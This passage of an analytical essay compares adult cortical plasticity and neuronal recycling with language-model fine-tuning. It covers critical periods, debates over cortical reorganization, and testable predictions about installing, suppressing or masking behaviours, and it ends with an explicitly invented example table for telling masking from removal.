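*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) makes the more basic objection that a language model has no evolved circuit to recycle, because it learns directly from written text with a general-purpose mechanism. This is right about pretraining, but fine-tuning can still recycle a circuit. The hypothesis needs a circuit that existed before the new skill, and it matters less whether evolution or earlier training produced it.

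The objection weakens the match between pretraining and evolution, because pretraining is itself a kind of education. Saldaña Ulloa cites estimates that children meet 10 million to 100 million words by adolescence, while competitive models train on trillions of tokens. That is at least 10,000 times as much text, though he treats such comparisons as rough because children also see, touch and talk to people. Fine-tuning a language model may be more like giving a short professional course to an adult who has already read most of the textbooks than like teaching a child in the first year of school.

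### Scripts that suit brains and data that suits networks

People had centuries to change their scripts. If scripts that the visual cortex handled badly died out, the surviving ones make the cortex look more adaptable than it is. Adult learners had more trouble with letters made from faces, which no culture adopted, than with Korean letters.

Fine-tuning data has no such history. Developers choose it to produce the behaviour they want, and it may suit the network badly. Reinforcement learning is the main exception, because the network learns from its own answers. Supervised training on another writer's answers can require a much larger change in the network.

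Some selection happens in fine-tuning too, since developers keep the training recipes that work and drop the rest. But researchers can correct for it by choosing material that fits the pretrained model badly, as Slocum and colleagues did with their false law of gravity. They can't do the same with reading, because no school could spend years teaching children a script designed to be hard to read.

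### What can change in a cortex and in a network

The scale of a change in cortex largely determines whether an adult brain can make it. *Visual maps and adult cortical plasticity* (Wandell, 2026) distinguishes three scales in the visual system. Individual synapses remain highly plastic. Features at the scale of one or two millimetres, such as which part of the visual field a patch of cortex responds to, become largely fixed after childhood, although treatments might make them changeable again. The layout of whole visual maps, which span centimetres, stays fixed.

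The large scale is fixed because it depends on long-range nerve fibres. Molecular gradients guide these fibres from the eye to their targets before the light-sensitive cells work. Experience can change the intermediate scale during a critical period early in life. Dense coatings called perineuronal nets then form around certain inhibitory neurons and stabilize the local circuits. In some regions the nets have formed by about the age of eight, when the critical period for vision ends.

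A rare condition shows how strongly incoming fibres influence what the visual cortex responds to. In people without an optic chiasm, where half the fibres from each eye normally cross, each hemisphere receives signals from both halves of the visual field. A single spot in the primary visual cortex then responds to two widely separated regions of that field. Wandell reports that these people can still read, navigate and play sports.

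A transformer has no comparable barrier. Full fine-tuning can change any weight, and because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an early component can influence a much later one without a new connection between them. The architecture still sets some limits, such as the number of layers and the restriction that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Within those limits, the learning rate and the data determine how far the weights move, and some move farther than others. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, Saldaña Ulloa found that the matrix producing the next-token scores moved about 3.2 times as far during training as the matrix representing the input tokens.

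Developers can imitate the end of a critical period by lowering the learning rate or freezing some layers, but they can undo this whenever they like. So the brain's anatomy forces it to keep much of its older circuitry, whereas a network keeps old circuits mainly because training changes the weights in small steps and the circuits remain useful. A network may be able to learn, with a lot of training, a skill that a patch of cortex could never support for lack of the right connections.

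When an adult brain fails to relearn a skill, the tissue may no longer be plastic enough. Michael May lost his sight at three and regained it in one eye after an operation 43 years later. Wandell describes scans in which the basic map of May's visual field had survived, except near the centre of gaze, yet his vision for fine detail remained severely impaired years after the operation. In a network, developers can at least rule out a lack of plasticity by raising the learning rate.

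Sensitive periods do not prevent all adult learning. As Bedny (2024) notes in *Neuroplasticity*, people go on learning new faces, words and facts throughout their lives. Adults can also learn to read.

### What researchers can measure

A brain scan combines the activity of many neurons in each voxel, so nobody yet knows whether the same cells respond to both words and limbs. In a network, researchers can intervene on one component at a time, rerun the experiment from the same starting weights, and train a control network that never had the old skill.

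Some tests are uninformative even with full access to the model. Saldaña Ulloa tested whether comprehension and production fail together in a language model. They can fail separately in people, since brain damage can destroy reading but spare writing, or the reverse. He counted the model as understanding an item if it gave the right word a higher probability than a paired wrong one, and as producing the item if the right word was its top choice.

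But a word that is the top choice has a higher probability than every other word, including the wrong one in the pair. A model that passes the production test therefore always passes the comprehension test, so no model can be the counterpart of a patient who can write but not read. Saldaña Ulloa tried two other designs and withdrew those results too. Scores calculated from the same next-token probabilities could not separate the two abilities, so a tester has to look inside the network to learn the state of a mechanism.

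### Takeovers that may only be apparent

Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that many apparent takeovers in the brain reveal capacities that were already there. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, list the three conditions that Makin and Krakauer require for true reorganization. First, a brain area must receive a new input (or, in motor cortex, send a new output). Second, it must perform a computation it does not perform in a typical brain. Third, other areas must use the result for a new function that affects behaviour.

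Blindness is one of Makin and Krakauer's main test cases. In blind people, the primary visual cortex responds to sound and touch, but the two researchers suggest that these inputs also exist in sighted people and become noticeable when vision no longer masks them. Higher visual areas may always have analysed shape or motion, whichever sense supplied the information.

Evidence from adults who lose part of their vision fits this argument well. In macular degeneration, the centre of the retina stops working. Wandell describes experiments in which the matching part of the primary visual cortex did not respond while patients looked at images passively, but did respond when they did a memory task, even with sounds or touches. Wandell's explanation is that other brain areas send task-related feedback there in everyone, but the signal from a healthy retina hides it. A researcher who scanned patients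 only during the task might instead conclude that hearing and touch had taken over the area.

In the 1980s and 1990s, several groups reported that adult maps shift by millimetres or more after such a loss. Wandell and his collaborators expected to find the same in macaques with damaged retinas, but the unresponsive zone hardly changed in seven and a half months. Some of the earlier researchers objected that brain scans measure neural activity poorly, but the team had also recorded electrical activity directly and found no significant response in the zone.

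The evidence on amputation is similar. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three adults before they lost an arm and for six months to five years afterwards. All three could still try to move the fingers of their phantom hand. A classifier trained on scans from before surgery identified which phantom finger they were moving during the last scan. It was about 90% accurate for two people and 67% accurate for the third, who already had trouble moving the hand before surgery. The lip area had not spread into the hand area.

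Earlier studies had reported such a spread. Schone and colleagues blame a method that assigned each piece of cortex to whichever remaining body part activated it most. Since nobody tested the missing hand, the method could not assign any cortex to it. Someone testing a fine-tuned model makes the same mistake if they measure only the new behaviour and conclude that it has replaced the old one.

Three people is a small sample, and surgeons had connected their cut nerves to other arm muscles, so the cortex may not have lost most of its input, according to a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain. Still, the maps looked much the same in 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier, although there were no scans from before their amputations.

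The best evidence against Makin and Krakauer comes from people blind from birth. Parts of their visual cortex respond more strongly to sentences with complex grammar and are sensitive to the difficulty of mathematical problems. Stronger activity also goes with better performance on grammar tasks. Xiao and colleagues accept the three conditions as a reasonable test of strict reorganization, but doubt that uncovering old inputs can explain all the findings. Bedny, whose research supports the view that visual cortex can take on entirely new functions, says that large-scale changes of this kind occur only in people blind from birth. Xiao and colleagues find the boundary less sharp, since people who lose their sight later also show some specialized responses, for example to the identity of voices.

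Data from infants complicate both positions. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* examined 475 infants, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults. In the infants, activity in the secondary visual areas was more closely coupled to prefrontal cortex than to the networks for hearing, touch and movement. Blind adults showed the same pattern, and sighted adults the reverse. The stronger link to prefrontal cortex in blind adults may therefore be present near birth, as Makin and Krakauer would expect, but experience still has a large effect on what the cortex ends up doing.

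*A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* points out that blind children learn different skills from sighted children from the start. For example, a blind baby recognizes her approaching father by his footsteps rather than his face. Blindness from birth therefore resembles different pretraining more than fine-tuning. Cases that come later in life, as fine-tuning comes late in a network's training, mostly show stable maps.

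Reading would probably fail Makin and Krakauer's test. Words reach the visual cortex through the eyes, like everything else we see, and untrained macaques already have visual features that distinguish words from nonsense strings. The clearest change is that language areas use the output of this visual processing. Failing the test would not count against neuronal recycling, which requires the old function to survive in part.

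The same conditions are useful for fine-tuned networks. The direction that triggers backtracking in a reasoning model already existed in the base model, but its effect on later text changed. This is a new use of the direction, without clear evidence of a new computation. The shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' small transformer are more plausibly new computations, although they combine rules that the network had already learned.

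### Predictions about installing a behaviour

Researchers can test recycling in networks only if they measure the precursor before fine-tuning. If they call a skill distant because the network struggled to learn it, no result could count against the hypothesis. They could, for example, measure how often the pretrained model succeeds over many attempts, or test whether a probe finds the intermediate results that the skill needs.

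If a precursor already computes nearly the right thing, fine-tuning only has to add a little to it, so a small amount of data should be enough. The 200 chat examples, for instance, were enough to extend cue-following to a new format.

Bedny describes a rival account of cultural skills, called cognitive gadgets, which puts more weight on new learning through general-purpose mechanisms. If it also explained fine-tuning better, precursors should matter less. The fairest test would compare two models that differ only in whether they have the precursor, for example because researchers filtered the relevant text out of one model's pretraining data. If both learned the new behaviour equally quickly, recycling would be wrong about that behaviour.

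When the precursor is far away, fine-tuning should need changes across much more of the network, much more training, or both. For unrelated facts, it is possible to calculate a minimum. An update that contains B bits can produce at most 2ᴮ different networks. To be able to learn any set of N random birthdays, each with 365 possible dates, training needs at least 365ᴺ different outcomes, so:

2ᴮ ≥ 365ᴺ, which means N ≤ B ÷ log₂ 365 ≈ B ÷ 8.5

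The 208-bit update that Morris and colleagues trained could store at most 24 random birthdays, yet it improved a Qwen model's performance in mathematics. Existing circuits can carry out most of the steps in a mathematical solution, but the update would have to store each birthday in full because those circuits can't predict a random date.

The distance between a pretrained model and a new skill depends on more than how much information it takes to specify the skill. For example, "work backwards from the result" is a short instruction, but reinforcement learning cannot teach this strategy to a model whose outputs never use it.

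The strongest evidence against this prediction would be a small, local update, trained on little data, that gave a network a complex skill after probes and thousands of attempts had found no trace of it. A single case might only mean that the tests had missed the precursor. If this happened regularly, distance from a precursor would be little help in predicting what fine-tuning can do.

### Predictions about stopping a behaviour

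Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in only two ways, with an unwanted answer or with a refusal. If the network's support for the first is a and its support for the second is b, then:

P(unwanted answer) = σ(a − b)

σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. If a − b is 2, the model gives the unwanted answer 88% of the time, and training that lowers the difference by 4 reduces this to 12%. If refusal has almost no support, so that a − b is 8, the model still gives the unwanted answer 98% of the time after the same change. Stopping a behaviour should therefore take little training when the model already has a strong competing mechanism, and most chat models have several, such as refusing, hedging or changing the subject.

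What happens to the old mechanism depends on how it connects to the competing one. If training shifts an input that both use, it can suppress the old mechanism, as DPO did with the toxic neurons. If the competing mechanism only adds a contribution later, it masks the old one. In both cases, a small change in the opposite direction should bring the old behaviour back.

Researchers could test the prediction by training two copies of a model to stop the same behaviour, after blocking the competing mechanism in one of them. If the blocked copy learned just as fast, with an equally small change to its weights, the prediction would be wrong. Both copies should start with the same probability of giving the unwanted answer. Otherwise, the blocked copy might learn more slowly because of a worse starting point rather than the blocked mechanism.

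The last prediction concerns capabilities that many skills share. The total loss in fine-tuning has two parts:

total loss = loss on the new behaviour + loss on everything else in the training data

Masking a capability can reduce the first part as much as removing it does, but removal also increases the second part because other skills stop working. Training should therefore favour masking. Weakening cue-following in Gemma similarly removed most of the model's benefit from good advice.

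This protection disappears if the training data never requires the other skills. Narrow fine-tuning lacks the second part of the loss, and a long run or a high learning rate may damage a shared capability as easily as any other. An unshared capability can also survive because the new training barely changes its weights, so survival alone is not evidence for the prediction.

Researchers could test this prediction by choosing two equally strong capabilities, one that many skills use and one that few do, and training a model on varied data to suppress both. The shared capability should more often remain in the model, masked but not removed. The prediction would fail if training removed both equally often and the skills that had used the shared capability still worked, unless patching showed that those skills had switched to another route.

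### Telling masking from suppression and removal

In a hypothetical case, a pretrained model can name the composers of 1,000 pieces of music, 50 by each of 20 composers. After fine-tuning, it answers "anonymous" every time. A tester has both versions of the model and a control model that never saw any text about these pieces. The tester uses 500 pieces to set up each test and the other 500 to score it. Guessing among the 20 composers would be right 5% of the time. The results below are invented.

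| Test | Result | Expected after suppression | Expected after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the composer in a middle layer | 85%, with a signal 97% as strong as before | A much weaker signal | About 5% |
| Pruning ten neurons in later layers | 76% of composers named correctly | Little effect | No effect |
| Activity copied from the pretrained model into the fine-tuned one | 4% named correctly | Most named correctly | Most named correctly |
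| Activity copied from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one | 83% named correctly | Fewer named correctly | About 5% |
| Relearning with 500 pieces | 81% on the other 500 after 20 steps | Fast | No faster than the control |

The tester should train the probe on the pretrained model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. A probe retrained on the fine-tuned model could compensate for a weaker signal and hide suppression. In this example, the signal is almost as strong as before, and the relearning result also indicates that the knowledge remains, so fine-tuning has not removed it. The control model reaches only 6% on the other 500 pieces after 2,000 steps, because knowing who wrote one piece rarely helps with another.

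Copying activity between the two models in both directions rules out suppression. The fine-tuned model still outputs "anonymous" when given a full-strength signal from the pretrained model, so the obstacle must come after the middle layer. When activity is copied the other way, the pretrained model can use it to name most composers. This is better evidence than the probe because it shows that a working network can use the information.

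Pruning then locates the mask. Deleting ten selected neurons restores the right answer for 76% of the pieces not used to choose them, while deleting ten random neurons restores it for none. If the effective neurons had been before the middle layer and deleting them had strengthened the composer signal, the tester should have diagnosed suppression instead.

Real results may conflict. Slow relearning would not overturn the diagnosis, because Luo and colleagues saw it even in networks that still held the old information. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the network stores the composers, so a failed probe would not prove that the information was removed. If 20 steps of training on half the pieces still restored the network's knowledge of the other half, that knowledge must have survived in a form the probe could not read.
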